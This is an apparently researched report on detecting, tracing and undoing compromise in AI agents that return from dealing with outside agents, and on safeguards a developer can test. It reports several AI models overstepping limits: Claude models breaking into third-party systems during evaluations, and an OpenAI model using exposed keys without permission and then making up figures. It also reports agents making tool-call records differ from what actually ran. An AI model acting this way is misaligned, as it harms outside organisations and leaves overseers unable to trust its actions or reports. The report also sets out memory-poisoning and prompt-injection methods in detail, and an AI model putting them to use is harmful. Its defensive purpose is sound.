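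A clear result is still informative because it lowers the chance that an agent is compromised from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. The company could run a second test on the 59 flagged agents. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 8 compromised agents and 2 or 3 uncompromised ones. If the first test is a model reading the memory file, a second model reading the same file would probably make many of the same mistakes, so side-by-side runs would be a better second test.

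Nobody knows what share of returned agents are compromised. If it were 1 in 10,000, a thousand returns would still produce about 50 false alarms and would usually include no compromised agent.

The 5% false-alarm rate also has to be measured on ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looked for signs of poisoned memory in the sequence of an agent's actions. The researchers first measured its false alarms in sessions where a defence had stopped an attack, then tested it on 4,360 harmless sessions in which agents recalled information from memory and drafted or sent a status email to their team.

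The detector flagged any session in which an agent recalled something and then sent a message. An agent that leaks secrets from memory does this, but so does one that looks up a deadline and tells its colleagues. The two differ only in who receives the message, which the detector was designed to ignore. A log that records actions without their reasons has the same weakness, as in Li and colleagues' example of the deleted file. A purchasing agent recalls prices and writes to people all day, so this detector would flag almost every return.

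### Anthropic's transcript search

Examining agents at scale also requires the developer to find all the relevant runs. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic started looking for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. By July 30, when it published the results, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

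Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident because, to work quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. According to The Indian Express (2026), the model had accidentally made its task impossible by giving its target the wrong network address, and it later read one person's private information. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9.

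A more accurate test would not have helped with runs that the search did not cover. A company with returning agents should therefore use records of network access and permissions to list the returns to examine, rather than rely on a model to pick out the runs that look relevant.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

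Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but four incidents are too few to show how often the search misses one. They were also similar, since all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. The base-rate problem is also severe. If the second stage wrongly flagged only 1 transcript in 10,000, it would still produce about 920 false alarms, while the four known incidents involved seven runs.

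Anthropic also changed its explanation of the runs it had already found. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. After the longer examination, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. A company in a hurry to readmit an agent could easily make the same mistake.

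### Three hundred clean probes

Suppose the company runs 300 tests on a returned agent and sees no failure. If the agent fails in a share *p* of such situations, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a returned agent passes all 300 tests, the company can be fairly confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still fail about ten times in a thousand sessions. In general, *n* clean tests put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

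The tests also have to be independent. Anthropic noticed that repeated answers from the same point in a run were highly correlated, so collecting more of them added little precision. Suppose the company's 300 tests are ten situations repeated 30 times each, and the agent always passes or always fails in a given situation. The company then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is about 26%.

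Most importantly, the limit applies only to situations like the ones the company tested. If the purchasing agent's memory contains an instruction that takes effect when it gets access to the code repository, 300 clean runs without that access would never trigger it. The company should therefore test the agent with a copy of the permissions it is about to receive. The tests should also include the dates, suppliers and requests that the agent will encounter next, because a random selection of tasks may contain none of them.

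### What Cohen proved

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. Either answer would be wrong, so the detector can't exist.

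The same reasoning rules out a perfect detector of compromised agents, at least for agents that can run any program. It may still be possible to tell whether a particular agent is compromised, and antivirus software is useful even though it can't be perfect. A detector can also avoid the contradiction if it sometimes returns "unsure" or gives false alarms. For example, a detector that rejects every agent never misses a compromised one.

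A false bank account number is easy to detect for anyone who has the right one, but the company lacks evidence about many other claims and can't test every situation the purchasing agent might meet. Cohen's proof doesn't explain these practical difficulties in examining the agent.

In the proof, the program that defeats the detector has to be able to run it. A compromised agent that could read the company's test tasks, or try out notes on its detector, could find something that passes, so the company should keep the tasks and the detector where its agents can't reach them. Cohen also pointed out that limiting what programs share can stop a virus from spreading even if nobody can recognise it.

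### Certifying the agent or discarding its state

A company can limit sharing in this way by discarding everything the agent brings back and starting again from the departure snapshot, so it doesn't need to know whether the agent was compromised. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a similar arrangement for electronic commerce. A "window shopping" agent visits vendors to find prices but has no authority to spend money or sign anything. When it finds a good offer, another agent that never leaves the owner's system completes the purchase. The owner can tolerate losing the shopping agent, but not an agent that could sign contracts.

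For the purchasing agent, the company would keep the price, delivery date and licence from the relay's form and discard the session and its memory. The main drawback is losing whatever else the agent learned, such as why it rejected a cheaper product. Recovering that might take an hour of work.

The earlier figures imply that an agent that has passed the test still has a 1 in 940 chance of being compromised. As a rough guide, keeping its state makes sense only if a compromise would cost less than about 940 times what the state is worth. If the state saves $200 of work, the break-even point is a loss of about $190,000, before counting the cost of the examination. A compromised agent with access to a company's code and credentials could easily do more damage than that. The 1 in 940 figure also depends on its assumptions, and the real chance would be higher if an attacker had studied the test.

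After discarding the agent's state, the company still has to examine the installation script, undo any changes to shared systems and close accounts that the agent opened. An agent restored from the snapshot is also as easy to deceive as it was before, so the same thing may happen if it meets the same supplier again. If the agent discovered that the supplier lies, the restored agent won't have that information. Staff should check such warnings and record them themselves instead of recovering them from the agent's notes.

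An agent that has spent three months on a software project with outside contributors may have hundreds of decisions in its memory that would take weeks to reconstruct. The company can restore the agent's standing instructions and tools from the snapshot taken before it left, check facts against the project's records, and examine only the remaining prose. As in state appraisal, the result can then determine how much access the agent gets. An agent with no suspicious changes might be allowed to read one repository, but not to have passwords or write to files that other agents load.

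Such a certificate should expire when the agent's memory, model or permissions change, because the examination covered only one combination of them. If the agent deals with outsiders every day, the company would have to examine it every day, which would make discarding its state attractive again.

After discarding the agent's state, the company can still keep the files in isolation and examine a sample to learn which suppliers try to influence its agents. A false alarm then takes a few hours of reading but doesn't delay anyone's work, and a missed compromise stays in files that no agent loads.

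## Tracing a compromise and undoing it

Suppose the company kept the purchasing agent's memory file after all, and its checks missed a false claim in it. On Friday, security staff discover that unreviewed monitoring software has been running with administrator rights on every server since Tuesday. They have to find out why an agent installed it, which other agents read the same material, and what to restore.

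### Why ordinary logs fall short

Most harnesses keep a log of tool calls. Here, the log would show that the purchasing agent exchanged messages with the supplier on Monday evening and wrote to its memory file, and that another session ran an installer on Tuesday morning. It would show no connection between these events. Because the harness loads the memory file without a tool call, the log may not even show that Tuesday's session read it.

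A log of prompts contains more, because it includes everything the model read before it ran the installer. But a long prompt can hold hundreds of pieces of text, and the log doesn't show which of them influenced the model. Searching for a phrase may not help either. Staff who suspect the words "security review complete" in Tuesday's prompt won't find them in the supplier's messages, because the harness summarized those messages and the agent then reworded the summary.

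Language models don't reliably reconstruct such connections afterwards. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a benchmark made from the logs of failed multi-agent runs. The best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer methods that follow the dependencies between events do better, but they still have to infer connections that the harness could have recorded.

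Researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks whether agents followed rules such as "get approval before acting". The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Recording every transfer of state

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record each time it moves text between an agent's stores of state. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer:

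| Transfer | What the harness does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Puts outside text or a tool result into the prompt | Source, integrity label and fingerprint of each piece, and the tool call that returned it |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | Fingerprints of everything it loads, and its decision to admit each memory |
| Compaction | Replaces older text with a summary | Which names, numbers and user constraints survive, and where to find the full transcript |
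| Memory write | Saves something for later sessions | Source pieces, writer, label and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | Merges several memories | Source entries, label, and any entries the new one replaces |
| Action | Runs a tool that changes something | Arguments, inputs, permission, and how often the agent has used the approval |
| Delegation | Gives a task to a sub-agent | Inputs, permissions and the sub-agent's result |
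| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state | Which versions of the files, transcript, memory and server cache it restored |

Each piece of text has an identifier. When the harness turns one piece into another, the record lists the identifiers of both, so staff can follow a claim even after its wording has changed. The records are short, and the full text stays in a separate store with restricted access. The company has to keep that text for as long as any memory derived from it exists, or staff will trace a claim back to a transcript that no longer exists.

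The records form a hash chain, in which each one includes a fingerprint of the one before. If somebody alters or deletes a record, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. Anyone who controls the whole store can still recalculate every fingerprint, so the company has to keep the store where no agent can write to it.

Ordinary code can do most of the checks on these records. It can compare the fingerprints of rule files, check that an order number survived compaction, and confirm that a sub-agent has no permissions its parent lacked. But a model is needed to judge whether a summary still contains a rule in different words, or how much authority a new memory deserves. Such a check requires an extra model call, and the model reads untrusted text that may contain instructions aimed at it.

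To reduce this risk, Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness extract the user's rules from trusted messages before any outside text arrives. After each compaction, a model checks whether every rule is still in the summary, and ordinary code rejects or repairs the summary if any rule is missing. The supplier's text could still mislead the model during the check, but it couldn't change the list of rules.

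### The trail of one false claim

With these records, staff could reconstruct the purchasing case as follows:

| Time | What happened | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:10 | The supplier's agent claims that the company's security team has already cleared the product | Observation: piece 41, untrusted, from the supplier's message channel |
| Monday 18:40 | The harness compacts the conversation, and the summary repeats the claim as a fact | Compaction: piece 41 is a source; the manager's rule about reviewing new software is missing |
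| Monday 19:00 | The agent saves "security review complete" | Memory write: entry 7, untrusted, derived from the summary |
| Tuesday 09:00 | A new session loads the memory file | Context assembly: entry 7 is in the prompt |
| Tuesday 09:20 | The session runs the installer | Action: administrator rights, no approval, entry 7 among the inputs |

Staff trace the identifiers from the installation back to the supplier's message. They also find that compaction dropped the manager's rule, which is a separate fault. If they only delete the false claim, compaction may drop the rule again during the next long negotiation, and a later session could skip the review even if no one has lied to it.

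The records prove that the morning session had read entry 7, but not that entry 7 caused the installation. To test whether it did, the company can rerun the session in a test environment several times with the entry and several times without it. If the session skips the review in nine of ten runs with the entry and one of ten without it, the entry is very probably the cause.

In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) describe records that support such reruns. Their system also checks each step against written rules and reports the first step that breaks one, though they have not yet published any measurements. In the purchasing case, that step would be the installation, unless the company also had a rule about what summaries must retain. So the first violation is a good place to start looking, but the cause may have occurred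 much earlier.

### A test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia built the recording system in Python and tested it on 240 runs. Half were harmless but included approved uses of special permissions, compactions and rollbacks, which a crude detector might flag. The other half contained planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each:

- outside instructions with a forged claim about where they came from
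- user constraints that disappeared during compaction
- memories that gained authority during consolidation
- an approval that an agent used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old state on the server running the model
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or misused untrusted data

They compared their records with two ordinary logging schemes, one based on a common standard for tracing AI systems (OpenTelemetry) and one that logged only tool calls:

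| Records | Faults detected | False alarms | Correct source step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full system detected 118 of the 120 faults. Without a model, it detected 110. The 10 it missed were all cases in which compaction had dropped a constraint without dropping any specific name or number that code could look for. A company that can't afford an extra model call at each compaction can still get most of the benefit from the version without a model.

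The links between pieces of text contributed most to finding the source. Without them, the system identified the correct step in 48.3% of faulty runs, compared with 65.0% without the approval records and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting.

Recording the transfers adds little overhead. Seven of the eight kinds of transfer took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds, and the eighth, compaction, took about 82. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the model-based checks and the storage of full transcripts and screenshots, which would account for most of the overhead.

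The detection figures are much less certain than the costs. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and each kind of fault leaves evidence in a field that their records contain and ordinary logs mostly lack. The test therefore shows that these fields are enough to trace these faults, but not what share of real compromises the system would detect. Zero false alarms in 120 harmless runs is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%.

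The design also assumes that the harness and the server running the model can be trusted. That assumption can fail, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face found ways to make the record of a tool call differ from what actually ran. An attacker may also flood the log with events or use a channel that the harness doesn't record. On OpenAI's package service, for instance, each agent's records might have shown an ordinary software request and a reply, with nothing linking one agent's request to what another agent read.

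### Finding every agent that read the material

Once staff have traced the installation back to the supplier's message, they can follow the same records forward. Li and colleagues trace in both directions using a graph of an agent system's goals, memories, tools and messages. An investigator picks a suspicious event, traces it back to where the material behind it entered the system, traces forward to everything that material may have affected, and then checks permissions and evidence of harm along the path. Li and colleagues built this as an add-on for OpenClaw and used it to reconstruct four staged attacks, including one that spread between agents. Four attacks are too few to establish how often the method would miss something the material had reached.

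The company's forward trace starts with every session that loaded entry 7, then adds every session that read something those sessions wrote. This list grows quickly. If six sessions loaded the memory file by Friday, each wrote two documents, and three other sessions opened each document, the list already has up to 42 sessions.

Most of these sessions probably did no harm. The list is long because the harness can't identify which part of a prompt shaped a document, so it has to treat everything a session wrote after reading entry 7 as possibly affected. Staff could suspend all 42 sessions and first examine those that installed software, changed permissions or dealt with this supplier. Discarding the state of short-lived sessions with little worth saving would be quicker than investigating them.

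The backward trace usually ends at the company's boundary, because A2A, the standard that connects agents from different companies, identifies only the immediate sender. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues add that A2A conversations have no owner, so any authenticated client with a valid conversation identifier can join, read the history and add text that affects later tasks. The identifier alone therefore doesn't show who wrote a given sentence. Standards for signed chains of delegation exist, but A2A doesn't require companies to use them.

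### Separating attackers from the agents they infect

If a company lacks complete records of who read what, it can look for agents whose behaviour changed after they talked to a suspect. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically for groups of agents that discuss a problem over several rounds. It distinguishes attack agents, which an attacker controls from the start, from infected agents, which give acceptable answers at first but switch to harmful or wrong ones after hearing from others.

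The distinction matters because infected agents keep spreading the attack. In one experiment, the researchers dealt with the attack agents after the first round but left the infected ones alone. By the third round, attack success was 11% higher for planted memories and 30% higher for attacks through tools than when they dealt with both groups. Likewise, shutting down the purchasing agent on Friday would not fix sessions that had already adopted its claim.

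INFA-Guard converts every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network compares these lists from round to round and estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker or infected. The system then applies the contact-tracing rule that an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours do, the system either clears it as a false alarm or flags its most suspicious neighbour. It replaces attackers with copies of a trusted agent and has a language model rewrite infected agents' replies.

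The defence cut the share of GPT-4o mini agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1% for tool attacks and from 38.3% to 6.1% for planted memories. When attackers argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions, the share fell from 59.3% to only 23.3%. In a group of 50 agents, it fell from 17.3% to 9.2%. The defence increased the text that models read by about 7% and the text they wrote by about 9%.

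INFA-Guard was sometimes outperformed by a rival defence, AgentSafe, which reduced successful tool attacks to 0.3% with agents running Qwen3-235B, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard. Both language models tested are old by current standards. Many of the tasks were quiz questions with a known right answer, which makes an infected agent much easier to recognise than in a software project. The detector also learned from artificial examples that the researchers had labelled.

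The method would have some gaps if applied to returned agents. It needs at least one round of conversation, and an agent can install software before that round ends. It also wouldn't detect carriers or dormant agents, because their answers look normal. The neighbour rule fails if agents share a channel that isn't on the map, such as a package service. Rewriting a reply also doesn't clean the memory file of the agent that wrote it.

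### Restoring files, memory and credentials

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cutting off access before looking for the cause. The company would revoke its agents' credentials, block outgoing traffic, stop automatic forwarding and synchronisation, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines. This limits further damage even if nobody yet knows which file is responsible. Staff would then save the logs and fingerprint the prompts, skills, tool descriptions, memories and settings before cleaning up, because cleanup would destroy this evidence.

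Next, the company rebuilds each of these from a copy that the compromise couldn't have reached. The right copy may be older than staff expect. The harm began on Tuesday at 09:20, but a backup from 08:00 that day already contains entry 7. The company needs one from before Monday at 18:10, when the claim arrived. If a compromise lies dormant, months could pass between its arrival and the harm, and the company could hardly find the right date without records of where each memory came from.

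The company has to remove the false record of a review from the agent's memory, along with any summaries and merged memories that repeat it. Telling the agent that the software was never reviewed isn't enough. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can accept a correction in conversation and later relapse, because the bad memory is still in storage and the harness retrieves it for another task.

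*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that saves a complete snapshot at every write, so that a user can ask to return to an earlier version. It scored about 10 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative without such snapshots in tests of question answering and summarising after a rollback. But restoring Monday afternoon's snapshot would also remove everything useful that agents had learned between then and Friday. With links between memories, the company could instead delete entry 7 and its descendants, though it would still have to examine the remaining entries from sessions that had read entry 7.

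*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes DREAM, a system that gradually weakens suspicious memories and reinforces harmless ones. This suits cases where nobody can identify a single bad entry, since harmful memories can become entangled with useful knowledge. In a group of agents that received malicious information, the system completed about 93% of its tasks. For a known false claim about a security review, deletion is simpler and easier to verify.

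A harness can also reload old turns from session history, so the company should keep a copy for investigators and remove or mark the bad turns in the version that agents can load. It also has to keep the record of approvals outside the transcript. Otherwise, a rollback could erase the agent's record of having placed an approved $18,000 order, and the agent might use the same approval to place it again. Shah and Kathrotia recommend counting how often an agent has used each approval, in a store that rollbacks don't touch.

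The company should replace every password and key that the affected sessions could read, because an outsider who copied a password still has it after the files are restored. It makes sense to issue the new ones only after rebuilding the agents' state, so that a compromised session can't read them too. Then the company can run a few harmless tests and restore network access in stages. It should bring back the affected agents together, so that they don't reinfect each other.

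A destructive compromise may also target the backups. The 2026 plan advises keeping the backup accounts out of ordinary agents' reach, preventing agents from expiring backups in bulk, and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

### Text left in the server's cache

The model may still have access to text that the company has deleted from the agent's files, memory and history. If an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps using the same KV cache, the model still works from the server's stored calculations on the deleted part.

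*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this changes what an agent does. The agent had to deliver a sensitive file to the company's finance desk. In an earlier branch of the conversation, text from an attacker had named a different recipient. The application had rejected that branch and deleted it from the transcript. The model received the same final request twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

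They ran this test on seven open models, with three ways for the text to enter and three wordings, for a total of 63 cases. The agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In 7 of those 25 cases, the deleted text had only stated a recipient and contained no command. Replacing the attacker's name in the cache with neutral text of the same length eliminated all 25 failures, so the length of the leftover text wasn't the cause.

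Of the seven models, Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of its cases, while three others never failed. All seven were fairly small, with at most 36 billion parameters, so the overall failure rate of 25 in 63 is weak evidence about large current models. But every model contained the leftover calculations, including those that did not use them.

A developer could easily overlook this problem. Zhang and Yang also tested the rollback function of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. It restored the transcript correctly, as designed, but it doesn't control the server's cache, and the agent still failed in 25 of 45 cases across five models. An investigator who read only the restored transcript would find no trace of the attacker's text. Warning the model helps but doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers repeated their original test on five of the models and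 told them to distrust rejected content, failures fell from 25 to 14 of 45 cases.

The server can fix the problem by rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the last accepted message, or loading a copy saved before the bad text arrived. Each method stopped every failure in the tests. Zhang and Yang estimate that rebuilding one conversation's cache on a shared server would take about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for the caches of all 64 customers.

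The problem arises only when an application continues with a saved cache after a rollback. Many servers are not affected because they reuse a cache only for text that is in the new request. It is unknown how commercial providers handle this internally, but a company using one can start a new session and resend the whole cleaned prompt, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest.

### Rewinding the agent and its files together

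Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring nothing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working folder together before each model decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

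On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only carry on from its mistakes, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. When the system restored the files but not the context, success was 65.9%. When it rewound the context but not the files, the agent lost its record of changes that were still there, and success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding.

The researchers also continued 50 failed runs both with AgentRewind and without it. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% when the agents just kept going. Most of the runs still failed even with an accurate checkpoint.

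AgentRewind is meant for honest mistakes, and a company would have to change it before using it against a compromise. The agent decides when to rewind, and an agent that believes the security review is complete has no reason to. The agent also writes the note that survives the rewind, and that note could carry the false claim back into the restored context. After a compromise, staff or a separate program should choose the checkpoint, and a person should write the note.

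### Effects outside the company

AgentRewind can restore files in the agent's working folder, but Zhuang and colleagues say it can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in other running systems. It does avoid repeating them, because it restores the earlier steps from its log instead of running them again.

The purchasing company can't make the supplier forget its maximum price, and it can't recall an email that somebody has read. It can change a leaked password but not its customers' leaked personal data. Copies of a public post may survive, and software that an agent published may already be running on strangers' computers. Text that the company's agent sent to other firms' agents may be in their memory files, where the company can't find or delete it.

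The company can offset some outside effects, though usually only with somebody else's cooperation. A supplier may agree to cancel an order, and a bank may be able to stop a payment if the company reports it quickly. The records show exactly what the agent sent, to whom and when, so the company can warn the right people.

A harness can also hold outgoing actions in a queue and check them before they take effect. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which such a queue reduced irreversible mistakes. A queue suits payments, orders and software releases, which can usually wait a few minutes. It's harder to use in a negotiation, because every reply to the supplier is an outgoing action and the agent can't continue until the reply has been sent.

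## Safeguards a developer can run and test now

The company has removed the unreviewed monitoring software and now wants its purchasing agent to get quotes for a backup service. It can put eight safeguards in place. A small team might adopt them in this order, starting with changes that need little or no new software:

| Safeguard | Strongest support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task, with a way to give up | Incident | The agent won't explore unexpected good offers |
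| No internal credentials while outside | Established practice, incidents | Staff have to supply facts the agent would otherwise look up |
| Instruction files the agent can't edit | Established practice, experiment on a related question | A person has to make every legitimate change |
| Warning about self-propagating messages | Controlled experiment | One paragraph, and perhaps more refusals |
| Fixed-format report | Controlled experiments on similar designs | The internal agent loses reasons and unusual details |
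| Fresh internal session | Controlled experiment on a related question | Some repeated work |
| Short-lived credentials | Established practice, incidents | A service to issue them, and jobs that fail when they expire |
| Approval for irreversible acts | Established practice | Staff time and attention |

"Established practice" means that security teams have long recommended the safeguard for people and ordinary programs, but usually haven't measured how well it works for AI agents. Every safeguard in the table has more than argument to support it, but none of the supporting experiments tested all eight together.

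### Before the agent leaves

A narrow task might be to get a quote from one supplier for backing up 40 servers, within two hours and below $20,000, with "no acceptable offer" as a valid result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. One incident with weakened safeguards isn't enough to tell how much a time limit would help an ordinary agent, but a limit is easy to set.

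Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) contains rules for outside organisations that test its models, and some of them also suit a purchasing agent. Testers should confirm that a task is solvable and phrase limits as instructions. The company running the agent should therefore write "Do not contact anyone except this supplier" in its brief. If the company writes "You can't reach anyone else" and this is false, the agent may explain away the evidence, as Claude did when it kept insisting that the real internet was simulated.

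The agent can ask for a price without a password for the code repository. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, describes an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only once, and its other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent took every action.

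Withholding credentials doesn't help if the agent can find some elsewhere. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, an OpenAI model given the simple task of finding earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up. The developer should search the agent's folders for forgotten keys before the agent deals with outside agents. Even the key that connects the harness to the model should stay outside the agent's environment, as Anthropic requires of its testers.

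NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers locked instruction files mandatory. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that only a person be able to change these files, by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit. The operating system should enforce the lock, because a harness can inspect a command before running it but can't control what the resulting program does next.

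This advice is based on the team's experience, not on measured results. The chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests that locking the standing instructions would help, since messages spread far less well from other files. But the researchers let agents choose where to store the message, and agents locked out of the standing instructions might use other files more effectively.

The warning about self-propagating messages has the best direct evidence of the eight, since a one-paragraph warning stopped all four action messages in that experiment. It might also make the agent refuse honest requests, such as forwarding a draft contract to the legal team. The company can check this by counting refusals in ordinary negotiations with and without the warning.

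### When the agent returns

The agent reports back on the fixed form described earlier. Tests of FIDES and similar systems support this design indirectly. In a purchase, the main thing the internal agent loses is the supplier's explanations, which the manager can still read in a file that no agent loads.

A fresh session then does the internal work. It receives the company's own instructions and the form, but none of the agent's notes. Experiments by Das and colleagues support this indirectly, because no model pursued the bad goal when the earlier session hadn't had it. NVIDIA similarly recommends deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly. Otherwise it gradually accumulates old keys, downloaded code and other projects' files.

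The fresh session needs access to install the backup software, so the company could issue a credential that works on two servers for 30 minutes. NVIDIA suggests a credential broker, a separate program that supplies such credentials on demand so that the agent's environment never contains long-lived ones. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens for the package service that were valid for a year. A shorter lifetime wouldn't have fixed the flaw that let them get the tokens, but they would have had to exploit it repeatedly, and someone would have been more likely to notice.

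The company also has to check permissions every time the agent uses them. In another of the agencies' invented cases, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool, and a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions it received when it started.

A person should approve anything the company can't reverse, such as a payment or the deletion of data. NVIDIA advises never storing an approval for later use, because an attacker could exploit a permission that someone gave for a good reason. If the company makes 200 purchases a year and each needs three four-minute approvals, staff would spend 40 hours a year on them. If staff had to approve each of a thousand tool calls per purchase, each purchase would take them nearly three hours even at ten seconds per call, and they would soon stop reading the requests.

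People make mistakes even when they have fewer requests to review. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. The approval screen should therefore show the supplier's bank account next to the one in the signed quote, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation.

A second model can screen actions before a person sees them. OpenAI offers this in Codex, its coding agent, for tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face attack, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. This supports adding a reviewing model but not removing the person, because some dangerous actions would still have gone unflagged.

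### Independent layers

After its summer incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Three layers that each stop 90% of harmful messages let through one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if they all fail on the same messages.

Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. For example, the form has no field for a false claim that the security team has approved the backup software. The fresh session doesn't load the notes that contain the claim, and the manager checks the company's own records.

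### A drill with a harmless message

The company can measure how well its safeguards work together by having a cooperating outside agent send a harmless test message during a negotiation. A friendly company could run this agent, or the company could run it itself on a separate account. The message contains an invented fact, such as the name of a warehouse that doesn't exist, and asks the purchasing agent to remember it and pass it on within the company. Each run uses a different invented fact, so staff can trace every copy to one negotiation.

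In October 2026, US agencies recommended related exercises for companies that train or test advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies suggest placing canaries, marked items that reveal when an agent has gained access it shouldn't have. They also recommend testing monitors with attacks by people and AI systems, but using AI systems for this only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems.

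The marked message asks agents to pass it on, and some may do so, so the company should run the drill in a copy of its internal environment, block the invented names in outgoing messages, and delete every copy of the message afterwards. One person should keep the list of names and be able to stop the drill. The staff who respond to alarms shouldn't know when the drill takes place, and their monitors shouldn't search for the names, since a real attacker's message wouldn't contain them.

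For each run, the team records whether:

- the purchasing agent stored the message in its notes or memory
- the message reached the internal environment
- an internal agent passed it on to another
- a monitor or a member of staff noticed it, and how long after its arrival

Searching for the invented name finds exact copies. But an agent may reword the message and leave out the name, so a person or a separate model should also read a sample of the files without a match.

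With 100 runs, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about ten percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard cuts a rate from 50% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the company needs about 93 runs with the safeguard and 93 without it. The runs should use different wordings and negotiations, because repeating one conversation adds little information. If a company can do only 30 runs and no message gets into its internal systems in any of them, the true rate is probably below 10%.

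Suppose the company does 100 runs with its old arrangement and 100 with the eight safeguards, and gets these results:

| What happened to the marked message | Old arrangement | Eight safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent stored it | 71 | 64 |
| It reached the internal environment | 58 | 6 |
| An internal agent passed it on | 22 | 0 |
| A monitor or member of staff noticed it | 9 | 11 |

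The safeguards had a large effect on what came back to the internal environment but little on what the agent stored, where the drop from 71 to 64 could easily be chance. With the safeguards, the true rate at which messages reach the internal environment is probably between 3% and 12%, and the rate at which internal agents pass them on is probably below 3%.

The company should examine each of the six messages that got through. If four came through the form's free-text box and two through a summary that the manager pasted into a request, the company can delete the box and talk to the manager to address problems that a better monitor would not have fixed.

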